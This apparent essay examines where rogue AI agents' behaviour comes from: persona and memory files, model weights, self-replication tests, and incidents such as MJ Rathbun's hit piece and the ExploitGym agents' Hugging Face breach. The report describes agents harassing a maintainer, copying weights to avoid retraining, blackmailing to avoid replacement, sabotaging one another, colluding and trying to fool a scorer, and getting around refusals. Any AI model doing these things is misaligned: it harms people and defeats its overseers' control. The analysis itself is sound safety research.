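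### The MJ Rathbun case

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes the best-documented case of a persona file apparently contributing to hostile behaviour. It began when Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, turned down a proposed change to its code.

Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteers have struggled to review a flood of poor contributions from coding agents, so they require a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement for an issue that Shambaugh had written up to help new programmers learn. He closed the pull request under the policy. The agent then researched him, published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his character, and linked to it in the Matplotlib discussion. The AI Incident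 Database's *MJ Rathbun* dates the incident to 11 February.

The post did some damage. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually when the commenters had read its post but not his reply or the full discussion.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and shared the agent's SOUL.md, which Shambaugh published in full. The file is only about 300 words long. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, push back against humans or AIs that try to intimidate it, swear when appropriate and support free speech. Its "only real rule" is not to be "an asshole" or leak private information. It contains no mention of retaliation and none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get a model past its safety training.

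Some of this comes from OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, which includes advice to have opinions and be resourceful before asking for help. It also includes an invitation for the agent to update the file "as you learn who you are". MJ Rathbun's version kept that invitation and a request to tell the user about any changes.

The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software, mainly by finding bugs, fixing them and submitting the fixes. The operator had the agent set its own reminders to look for new projects and check for replies, and had it write a blog, which was easier to follow than a stream of messages. After that, the operator said, they supervised it only through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. The operator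 denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and recalled only telling the agent afterwards to act more professionally.

The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. It used several models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it did, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. Shambaugh's account does not name the models, and it's unclear which one wrote the attack, so nobody can run a clean swap test, which would repeat the episode with the same model and a different persona file.

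### Did the operator order the attack?

After Shambaugh asked for help analysing the agent's activity, a reader showed him how to reconstruct it from public GitHub data. The agent had worked continuously for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh regards this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The long run makes it very unlikely that a person was doing all the work by hand, but it shows much less about who had the idea, since someone could have sent the agent a one-line instruction at any point. The software developer Willison (2026) similarly pointed out at the time that an operator can easily prompt an agent to do this sort of thing while staying in control of it.

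Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

He favours the first explanation for several reasons. The agent produced long posts in quick succession, with invented facts and many habits typical of AI writing, whereas the operator's writing had spelling mistakes and a different style of apostrophe. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be strange if the operator had been trying to cause trouble. According to a comment from the agent's account, the agent was told to stop arguing with maintainers only after the incident, although the comment was muddled about who gave that instruction.

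But the operator is anonymous, has an obvious reason to play down their role, and could have invented the persona file. The only logs are the public GitHub activity. Someone launched a cryptocurrency token named after the agent within an hour or two of the story spreading online, which suggests a possible financial motive, though Shambaugh thinks an unconnected opportunist is more likely. His percentages are a careful guess by someone who was also the victim.

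It is also uncertain who wrote the persona. The line about being a programming God contains a spelling mistake and looks human-written, while other lines read as if a model wrote them. The operator did not know when the lines about refusing to stand down and championing free speech had appeared or changed. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some lines, the agent added or changed others, and the operator supervised the result only loosely. Authorship matters for assigning blame, but the harness would load the same words whoever wrote them.

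If the agent did act alone, the case suggests that a fairly mild persona can be enough to produce hostile behaviour. Shambaugh points out that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked through their websites. But the agent also had a goal that Shambaugh was blocking, a blog where it could publish and an operator who had told it not to ask before responding. Shambaugh didn't also reject code from an agent with the default SOUL.md, so we can't know how much the changes to that file contributed.

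MJ Rathbun was also a borderline case of a rogue agent. The attack may have been unauthorised, but the operator could have stopped the agent at any time and chose to leave it running for another six days. Nothing in Shambaugh's account suggests that it tried to copy itself or avoid being shut down. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator eventually deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. By then its persona file was public, so anyone could load it into a new OpenClaw agent. The new agent would have MJ Rathbun's persona, but none of its history unless another copy of its memory survives.

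### How a harmful instruction persists

A more general problem is that text an agent reads once can become part of what it reads at the start of every session. MJ Rathbun would be an example of this if it did acquire part of its persona from Moltbook.

Suppose an agent opens a web page that contains a hidden instruction to treat a certain stranger as its owner. If the model follows the instruction, the effect should end with the conversation unless the model also saves the instruction as a memory. In that case, the harness can load it again next week, even if the page has disappeared. The instruction then appears among the agent's notes, next to true facts about its user, possibly with no sign of where it came from.

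Chen and colleagues call this kind of change a *self-state attack*. An attacker takes control of the agent's decisions, for example through a hidden instruction, and the agent then alters its own memory, persona or configuration. The researchers compare this to the *confused deputy* problem in computer security, where someone tricks a trusted program into misusing its authority.

They also give a simple formal account of why it is hard to prevent. For any resource R, such as a file, let L(R) be the operations that the agent legitimately performs on it, and A(R) the operations that an attacker would have it perform. If the attacker wants the agent to delete the user's photographs, and the agent's work never involves deleting them, then A(R) includes something outside L(R). The operating system can forbid that operation without affecting the agent's normal work. In a self-state attack, however,

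A(R) ⊆ L(R).

The agent needs every operation that the attacker needs. The operating system can detect that the agent added a sentence to its memory file, but not whether the sentence is a preference about appointment times or an order from a stranger.

Chen and colleagues tested defences by inserting 43 harmful operations into records of a real agent's activity. Restricting changes to the instruction and configuration files, monitoring the memory files and making regular backups worked against most types of attack, but a few remained indistinguishable from normal updates. Memory is especially hard to protect because locking it stops the agent from learning anything that lasts, while locking SOUL.md only stops the agent from revising its own persona.

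Memory can also undermine a persona file that nobody has tampered with. In Tallam's experiment, about two-thirds of a change in style remained after the original persona was restored. The memories came from repeated interactions in which users rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent decided which of these to store. A judge model scored how closely the agent's answers matched whichever persona file was in use. The score was 7.0 in every condition except after the restoration, when it fell to 3.6. Someone who checked only the persona file would have found the correct, cautious text and had no warning that the agent still behaved differently. The same could happen with a rogue agent whose persona file looked harmless.

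### An attempt to take over an agent's identity

Live agents often change their files, even when nobody is attacking them. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) analyses three agents, Ash, Doug and Mira, that ran on the chat service Discord for 22 days in February 2026. Over 335 sessions they made 707 edits to text files (about 32 a day), including 71 to MEMORY.md. Only 77 of the edits came from sessions that the study used as case studies, and the rest came from the agents' other activity.

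Many of the files were more elaborate than notes. Ash wrote a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook, Doug and Mira wrote a long joint essay on how autonomous agents think, and Doug worked out a protocol for communication between agents. According to the study, no researcher had prompted them to write any of this. Someone looking for one harmful sentence in these agents' files would have had to read through a lot of harmless text.

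On 11 February an attacker tried to replace Ash's identity. The study compares three complete versions of Ash's MEMORY.md, one from a week before the attack and two from during it, ten minutes apart. In the last version, the agent's name was still "Amber" and the attacker still controlled the contents of its memory.

Ash went back to its original name in a separate recovery session, but the study found no record of anyone overwriting MEMORY.md during that session. Someone may have repaired the file without leaving a record. Or the old name may have come from another file or from the conversation, while the attacker's text stayed in MEMORY.md. In that second case, Ash would have answered to its old name while still loading memories that an attacker had written.

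The takeover shows that an attacker can replace an agent's name and memories without changing the model's weights. Showing that the attacker also gave Ash a lasting new aim would require evidence of what "Amber" did in later sessions.

### Text needs a model that will act on it

None of these files does anything until a model reads it. MJ Rathbun's ability to write code, research a stranger and compose an insult came from the models it used, not from its SOUL.md. If all of those models had refused to attack Shambaugh, the persona file could not have carried out the attack itself. Tallam suggests that safety training often still influences behaviour more than simple changes to an agent's description of itself, which is why plain text instructions do not usually override it. On this view, the model is the dangerous part, and the text file is not itself a rogue agent.

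This is true, but many different models can use the same file, because any capable language model can follow instructions written in English. An adapter normally works with only one base model. If one company refuses to serve the agent, the operator can try another, and so can the agent if it has the necessary access. MJ Rathbun was already switching between providers for other reasons. A refusal therefore stops the agent only if every other capable model available to it also refuses, including open-weight models retrained to be less cautious.

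Models can also refuse a request more easily when it is plainly harmful. Most of MJ Rathbun's persona file concerned confidence and tone, and a model would have had little reason to object to it in advance. Many people would happily use a blunt, opinionated coding assistant. If the file contributed to the attack, it did so only in combination with a particular task and a particular rejection, neither of which it mentioned.

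The choice of model is still a constraint. A long-running agent needs a model that can keep track of a complicated task, and in early 2026 only the most capable models could do this. Models may also respond quite differently to the same persona, so moving the files to another model could produce a milder agent or one that hardly works.

By the restart test, the identity of an agent that already runs on widely available models still lies in its text, but the memory is harder to replace than the persona. Anyone could write another 300-word persona like MJ Rathbun's in a few minutes, while a memory file may contain months of contacts, unfinished plans and lessons about what works. An agent that only aimed to make money by fraud might be able to start again without these. If it aimed to pursue a particular person or complete a long and complicated plan, the memory file could be the one part that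 nobody else could recreate.

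## When does a rogue agent need weights of its own?

An agent built from text files and a public model can download the weights again if it loses them. If an agent's weights exist nowhere else, someone has to keep at least one copy of a very large file, along with hardware that can run it, or the agent is permanently lost.

Few rogue agents would need to accept this weakness. Custom weights could make an agent more capable than one running on a public model, but recent comparisons suggest the lead lasts only months. Private retraining can also change how a model behaves, though a file much smaller than the full weights may hold most of the change. In the two best-known replication experiments of 2026, the agents copied only weights that anyone could download.

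### Three ways to come by a weight file

If investigators seize a server and find a rogue agent stored with 100 gigabytes of weights, they can't infer from the file's size how scarce those weights are.

| Where the weights came from | Could someone else get the same weights? | Bespoke? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's closed model, copied out | Only from the laboratory or from whoever took them | Yes |
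| An open-weight model, fully retrained in private | The original, yes; the retrained version, no | Yes |
| An unmodified open-weight model that the agent carries with it | Yes, by downloading them | No |

An agent might keep its own copy of a public model so that it doesn't depend on a company that could close its account or a download site that could block it. But the copy would be easy to replace if someone deleted it.

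Copying a closed model's weights is much harder than copying a persona file. A thief would have to get the weights out of the provider's data centre, or the model would have to copy them out itself, perhaps while working inside the laboratory.

There is some evidence that a model might try to copy its own weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues with Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, the model copied its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in the control condition. This was a controlled test with a specific trigger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

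### How long a capability lead lasts

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026. Overall, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On cybersecurity, a skill that many rogue agents would need, it was closer to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

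Other estimates are similar. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi thinks one can make a case for a lag of four to seven months, with several caveats. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average at about three months in October 2025.

These figures compare models by public release date, and thezvi's also leaves out Anthropic's more powerful Mythos class. A laboratory's unreleased model could be much further ahead, and would be the most attractive one to steal. But a stolen model stops improving unless someone keeps training it, while public models continue to catch up.

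An agent that runs simple scams may gain little from the lead, but one that has to break into well-defended systems, or stay ahead of defenders who use the newest models, might gain a great deal while the lead lasts.

### Does an unusual disposition need bespoke weights?

An unmodified public model is an unreliable base for a rogue agent because it sometimes refuses. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research asked Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to break into a test server and copy itself there. It refused in 77 of 124 runs, and in 327 of 421 runs in a later stage with a different target. A model retrained to always comply would make a much more dependable agent.

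However, getting rid of refusals doesn't take a long training run. In Air and colleagues' experiments, presenting the task as a security competition or a safety evaluation was sometimes enough. CAISI also points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The emergent misalignment experiments showed that an hour or so of adapter training can make a model broadly malicious.

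A rogue agent might need weights of its own to keep a stable aim for months. In Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiments, much of the effect of the good examples survived later training. If a developer built an aim into a model from the start, there might be no public base model close enough to replace it. But the experiments only tested how models answered questions about hypothetical scenarios. Nobody has shown that a persistent rogue aim requires training on this scale, or that an adapter couldn't produce one.

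### When an adapter can replace full retraining

John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, compared adapters with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following and reasoning data, using adapters of many ranks. On small and medium-sized datasets, the adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning if they covered all the layers and the researchers chose a suitable learning rate. When a dataset exceeded an adapter's capacity, the adapter learned more slowly than the full model. Adapters attached only to the attention matrices, the part of each layer that relates words to one another, also did worse.

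In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Schulman and colleagues explain this by counting how much there is to learn. A written example contains information in every word, but a score for a whole attempt may supply only about one bit (it worked or it didn't). Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each therefore gives the model about

10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits.

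A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, which is more than enough. The same counting method gives roughly 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, and an adapter of fairly low rank could hold that too.

This weakens the argument that long training must produce a large, irreplaceable file. If someone spends months rewarding an open model for pursuing some goal, the result may still be a public base and an adapter. An adapter may not be enough for training on a huge body of new text, because the model has far more to learn.

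But Schulman and colleagues measured how well the models learned their tasks, and two equally skilled models can have different characters. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment, for example, a rank-1 adapter caused far more broad misbehaviour than full fine-tuning did. So an adapter could perform its tasks as well as a retrained model and still be a poor copy of the agent.

### Compressing the difference between two models

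Someone who already has a fully retrained model doesn't need to train an adapter to make it smaller. They can subtract the public base from it. If W is a weight matrix in the base and W′ is the same matrix after retraining, the difference is

Δ = W′ − W.

Δ has as many numbers as W, so subtraction alone saves no space. The saving comes from storing Δ roughly. In *BitDelta* (2024), Liu and colleagues kept only the sign of each number in Δ, plus one scale factor s for the whole matrix. Anyone with the public base can then rebuild an approximation of the retrained matrix:

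W′ ≈ W + s × sign(Δ).

Each difference now takes one bit instead of sixteen. For a model with 70 billion weights, this shrinks the file of differences from 140 gigabytes to about 9. After Liu and colleagues adjusted the scale factors, the rebuilt models performed almost as well as the originals on standard benchmarks.

In *Language Models are Super Mario* (2024), Yu and colleagues randomly deleted 90% or more of the differences between the fine-tuned and base weights and scaled up the rest to compensate, with little loss of performance. The method worked when fine-tuning had changed the weights only slightly, but failed for models with much larger changes from continued pretraining.

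The boundary between a retrained model and an adapter is therefore blurred. A moderately retrained private model can be stored as a public base plus a file of a few gigabytes, which is easier to hide and copy than the full weights. If the retraining was very heavy, the full weights may be the only accurate version. A closed model copied out of a laboratory has no public base to subtract, so it can't be compressed this way, though storing each weight with fewer bits can still shrink the file.

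If a model behaved maliciously only in unusual circumstances, rounding its differences from the base model to one bit might remove that behaviour without changing its benchmark scores. Someone would have to run the compressed version as an agent to find out.

### Rebuilding a model from its answers

An agent that couldn't access its weights might try to train a replacement on its own output. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested a version of this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a pretrained model with only 600 million weights. Hintze fine-tuned it to write out a short program, the "genome", which could train a new model. The new model had the same architecture but started from random weights. It learned to reproduce both the genome and its parent's probabilities for each next word.

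The new model trained on about 2 billion tokens (pieces of text) for two days on a rented data-centre GPU. It could then copy the genome almost perfectly, but it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on a set of benchmarks. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41%, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so the limit is uncertain. The new model was better at reproducing facts its parent gave with the most confidence, and worse on text unlike its parent's usual output.

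Copying a weight file, by contrast, is exact. If a rogue agent trained a successor in Hintze's way, the successor would inherit its instructions but lack much of its ability. Starting from a strong public model should work far better than starting from random weights, since the successor would already be competent. thezvi regards GLM-5.2 as partly a product of training on Claude's outputs. If so, text from a closed model can help make an open model capable, though GLM-5.2 is still a different model from Claude.

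### What the replication tests measure

*RepliBench*, AISI's set of replication tests, divides replication into four areas: obtaining resources such as computing power, copying out weights, setting up a model on new hardware, and staying there. Air and colleagues report that on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers seven frontier models, none of which could yet complete the whole process. They were good at tasks such as navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to set up working copies and keep access to them.

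Testing each task separately is useful here because only an agent that depends on a closed model's weights has to extract them from a protected system. However, AISI warns that a model that passes every separate task might still fail to combine them.

### What Palisade's agents copied

Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence. In each run, they prompted an agent to break into a particular server and install a working model and harness there. They counted the run as a success if the new model answered requests.

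The open-weight models copied themselves. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the files for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install instead.

| Model in control | Weights it installed | Success, excluding refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 13% | 13% |
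| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% | 15% |

Excluding refusals, the older Claude Opus 4 reached only 6% and GPT-5 reached 0%. All the Claude and GPT models used the same custom harness, so the difference between 81% and 33% is reasonable evidence that the weights had a large effect on ability. Comparisons with the Qwen models are less reliable because those models used other harnesses and handed the copying to a second agent.

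The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second stage and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland and from there to India, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes and without further human help.

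The test conditions favoured the agent. Air and colleagues built the target servers themselves, giving each one simple weakness and none of the usual defences. They left login details where a successful intruder would find them, told the agent which server to attack, and provided enough graphics processors and storage. They think finding suitable servers on the real internet would probably be the main difficulty.

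The study is good evidence that current models can complete the sequence when the targets are easy, but it doesn't show that they would choose to. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, some outside experts were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents acting on their own.

### Were Palisade's copies the same agent?

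The Qwen copies were the same agent in almost every practical sense. Each had the same weights, the same kind of harness and, in the demonstration across four machines, the same prompt. Their set-ups differed slightly, for example in the start-up script. They didn't need a full record of what the previous copy had done.

Yet none of these agents had custom weights. Anyone could download the Qwen models and the harnesses, so under the restart test only the prompt distinguished one of these agents from any other installation. Air and colleagues published the prompts too. In a minority of successful runs, an agent noticed that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a public model repository, and downloaded them from there without any suggestion from the researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often.

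When Opus 4.6 installed Qwen, it made a new agent rather than another Opus 4.6. That agent could have the same instructions, but it would have Qwen's abilities and tendency to refuse. If it then tried to make a copy of its own, the best guess for its success rate would be Qwen's 19% rather than Opus 4.6's 81%. A prompt can give another model the same aim, but that model may be much worse at pursuing it.

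A less capable successor on public weights might still be good enough for a rogue agent whose only goal was to have its work continued. An agent that needed Opus-level ability would have to keep using Anthropic's service or obtain Opus's weights.

### What Anthropic's agent installed

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a post warning that small AI models may be months away from being able to copy themselves between household devices without a data centre. The post describes two main experiments, which news reports often treated as one.

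In the first, researchers split Google's open-weight Gemma 4 across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. According to Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026), each box held two of the model's layers, and together they produced 0.39 tokens, or less than one word, per second. No single box contained a usable model. Unplugging one box would stop this copy from running, unless another box held the same two layers.

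The second experiment used eight simulated Android devices on a closed network, and the connection the agent used had no password. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it was far too large for the devices. In four of five runs, it found all eight devices and installed a small Llama model from Meta on each. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that no other open-weight model completed the full test.

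Smaller models could do parts of the job. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, Infobae reports, but made mistakes when carrying out all the steps in order. Anthropic extrapolated from the past improvement of small models and estimated that one could have the necessary ability by the end of 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that Anthropic expected small models that copy their own weights to follow soon afterwards. The 2026 estimate relies on a general index of model capability, which Anthropic's researchers treat as a rough guide.

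Even a large network of such devices would have little computing power. Anthropic considered a network the size of Kimwolf, a recent criminal network of nearly two million hijacked Android devices. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, Anthropic estimated that such a network could run about 133,000 copies of a model, with the combined power of at most 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Each copy would be spread over about 15 devices and would run very slowly.

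### The critics' objection

Many critics objected to the word "self-replicating". Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) quotes Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Meta, who pointed out that the capable model ran on separate servers and that the network was deliberately insecure. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the same objection. In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) quotes Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech calling the term "somewhat of a misnomer".

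The critics are right that GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself. It installed a weaker model on eight devices, and nothing in the reported results suggests that any of these installations could have taken over its role. Wiping the eight devices would have left the controlling agent intact, but switching off the server running GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread.

The objection doesn't apply to Palisade's experiments with open-weight models, where Qwen did copy itself and the copies sometimes made further copies. The experiments' weaknesses were their easy targets and expensive hardware. Neither experiment showed a capable model copying itself between ordinary household devices.

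Other critics questioned how urgent the danger was. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Infobae notes that Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from the idea that open weights are dangerous, but adds that this doesn't make the experiment false. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider that AI models might spread by themselves, but warned that nobody knows how likely it is.

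### Copies that improve without new weights

Anthropic also found that when each copy of Qwen3.5-9B left notes for the next, the success rate for getting a model running rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, according to Infobae. What the later copies had learned was stored in the notes, while the weights stayed the same.

Hintze argues that a model which copies its weight file exactly can't evolve, because selection needs differences between copies. This holds for the weights, but notes can change from one copy to the next, and useful notes can spread. The notes also seem to have helped more than expert advice did. Infobae reports that access to Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, didn't improve the small model's results, because the small model couldn't form useful questions. If someone wiped every device but missed the notes, the part of the later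 copies that can't be downloaded would survive.

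## How can one tell which part is responsible for what an agent did?

When an agent does something harmful, its weights, files and situation may all have contributed, and a record of the incident won't show how much each mattered. The swap test, which replaces one part and keeps the rest, can help. But a single swap can mislead, because the same persona file may have a large effect on one model and almost none on another.

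### A swap test with two models and two files

Investigators can deal with this problem by testing every combination. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, they run each pairing of two models and two persona files many times in the same setting and count the runs in which the agent misbehaves.

| | Benign file | Hostile file | Effect of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 40% | 38 points |
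| Model B | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| Difference between models | 1 point | 35 points | |

Someone who tested only model A would blame the file, which raised misbehaviour from 2% to 40%. Someone who tested only the hostile file would blame model A, because model B misbehaved in just 5% of runs with the same text. Statisticians call the gap between the file's two effects the *interaction*:

(40 − 2) − (5 − 1) = 34 points.

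Most of the misbehaviour therefore belongs to the combination of model A and the hostile file, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them. Going from model B with the benign file to model A with the hostile one raises the rate by 39 percentage points. If you change the file first, the file accounts for 4 of those points and the model for 35. If you change the model first, the model accounts for 1 point and the file for 38. Working out what would stop the behaviour is easier, since replacing either model A or the hostile file brings the rate down to 5% or less.

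The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of runs. With 100 runs of each pairing, the margin of error on the 34-point estimate would be about 11 points either way. With 10 runs, it would be about 35 points, so the interaction could easily be due to chance. A real incident is usually one run of one pairing. In the MJ Rathbun case, outsiders don't even know which model wrote the attack.

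The same design works for an adapter, as in the emergent misalignment experiments. But unlike a text file, an adapter usually can't be moved unchanged from model A to model B. Investigators would have to train a second adapter for model B on the same data, and any difference in the results could then come from the new adapter rather than the model.

### The same scenario with different models

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several companies into the same fictional office. Each model played Alex, an agent that could read and send a company's email and was instructed to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was moving away from this goal, that an executive named Kyle was about to replace Alex with a model that shared the new priorities, and that Kyle was having an affair. Anthropic measured how often each model tried to blackmail him.

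| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% |

The rates for Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1 each come from 100 runs. At that sample size, the difference between 96% and 80% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 80% and 79% could easily be.

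Anthropic also changed the scenario while keeping the models the same. None of the models misbehaved in a version where the emails clearly said that nobody would replace Alex, and Alex had no special goal that could conflict with the company's plans. A threat of replacement or a conflict of goals was enough on its own to make at least some of them misbehave. With the same weights, Claude Opus 4 went from no sign of blackmail to 96%, while Llama 4 Maverick stayed at about zero in both versions. This is the same pattern as in the invented example, with a larger interaction.

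But only part of what changed was in the agent's own files. Alex's goal was in its system prompt, which someone could copy to another server. The threat and the affair were in emails it happened to read at work. If someone restarted Alex elsewhere with the same weights and prompt, it might behave well until it read similar emails. An agent's situation, which isn't part of the agent, can therefore partly cause its behaviour.

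The rates are not necessarily a fixed property of each model. The researchers deliberately made blackmail look like the only way for Alex to protect its goal. The emails implied that honest persuasion had failed, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. A short addition to the prompt also raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from about zero to 12%. Anthropic had developed its first demonstration with a Claude model, and the final scenario may have suited some models better than others.

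Models may also differ in how readily they recognise a test. When the researchers told Claude to consider whether the situation was real before acting, it misbehaved less in the runs where it said it was in a test, so a model that recognises tests more easily could look safer than it is. Models also often misbehaved despite direct instructions not to, so adding a prohibition to an agent's files wouldn't reliably prevent the behaviour.

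### The same model with different instructions

The opposite experiment keeps the weights fixed and changes what the agent reads. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a version that Anthropic ran in 2026. Researchers started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and gave them the same Python software to rewrite, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. None had any information about the others at first.

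Over four hours, the copies came to believe that the others were deliberately getting in their way. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another copy's work. Some used self-replicating malware. This happened with every model Anthropic tested.

An investigator wouldn't find a bad part in any one of these agents. All three had the same weights, and an instruction to use Rust is no more hostile than one to use Go. The likely cause was giving incompatible instructions to three agents working on the same software. One could test this by running three copies that all had to write Rust and counting how often they sabotaged each other.

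The choice of model still affected how the conflict ended. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 more often ended the conflict by force or failed to end it. SecurityWeek doesn't give the number of runs, so it's hard to know how precise the 98% is. The most advanced models often locked the others out before negotiating, so the figure also doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 avoided sabotage.

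*Measuring What Persists* instead changed the files of a single agent, Ada, and compared its answers with those of the same model without Ada's identity document. On a question about Ada's voice and status, the 200 answers with the document had 55 different openings, defined as the first ten tokens, while the 200 without it all had the same opening.

The effect varied between questions. The paper measures the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to about 0.83, for distributions with no overlap. Adding the document moved the answers by at least 0.73 for three of the seven questions, and by 0.27 to 0.61 for the other four. The paper's explanation is that in the first group the document fills a gap, while in the second it has to displace answers that training has already made likely. If this is right, the effect of a text file depends on what training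 has left open, even within one model.

This is good evidence that Ada's manner comes largely from text. It is much weaker evidence about what Ada would do, because the measurements concern the wording of answers, not actions or goals. The measurements also come from only one agent. Its developer judged the quality of its answers himself and used the agent as a collaborator on the research.

One of the paper's own results shows how easily such tests can go wrong. Ada at first seemed to lose some of its identity in very long sessions, but the experiment had filled the context by repeating a single bureaucratic passage. When the developer used varied text instead, the effect was no longer measurable at up to 150,000 tokens, so the repetition had caused the change rather than the length.

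### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is harder to explain than any of these experiments, because several possible causes were present at once and nobody had set out to separate them. It began when OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a known vulnerability in a program it was given to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but many could install software through the same internal service, Artifactory.

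The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

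On 8 July one agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program threw away the output of the faulty code. It had noticed other agents using Artifactory and found that it could create folders there, so it created one whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in this way. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

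The agents soon learned to calculate the flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Much of their work over the next few days, including the attack, was an attempt to understand or fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

The agents hoped to find clues in private records of other test runs on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server return private files, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code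 repositories. About 700 agents had taken part by the time Hugging Face locked out the last of them on 13 July.

### The models, the safeguards and the tasks

About 95% of the attackers used an internal research model, and the other 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other abilities. Both traits would make an attack like this more likely.

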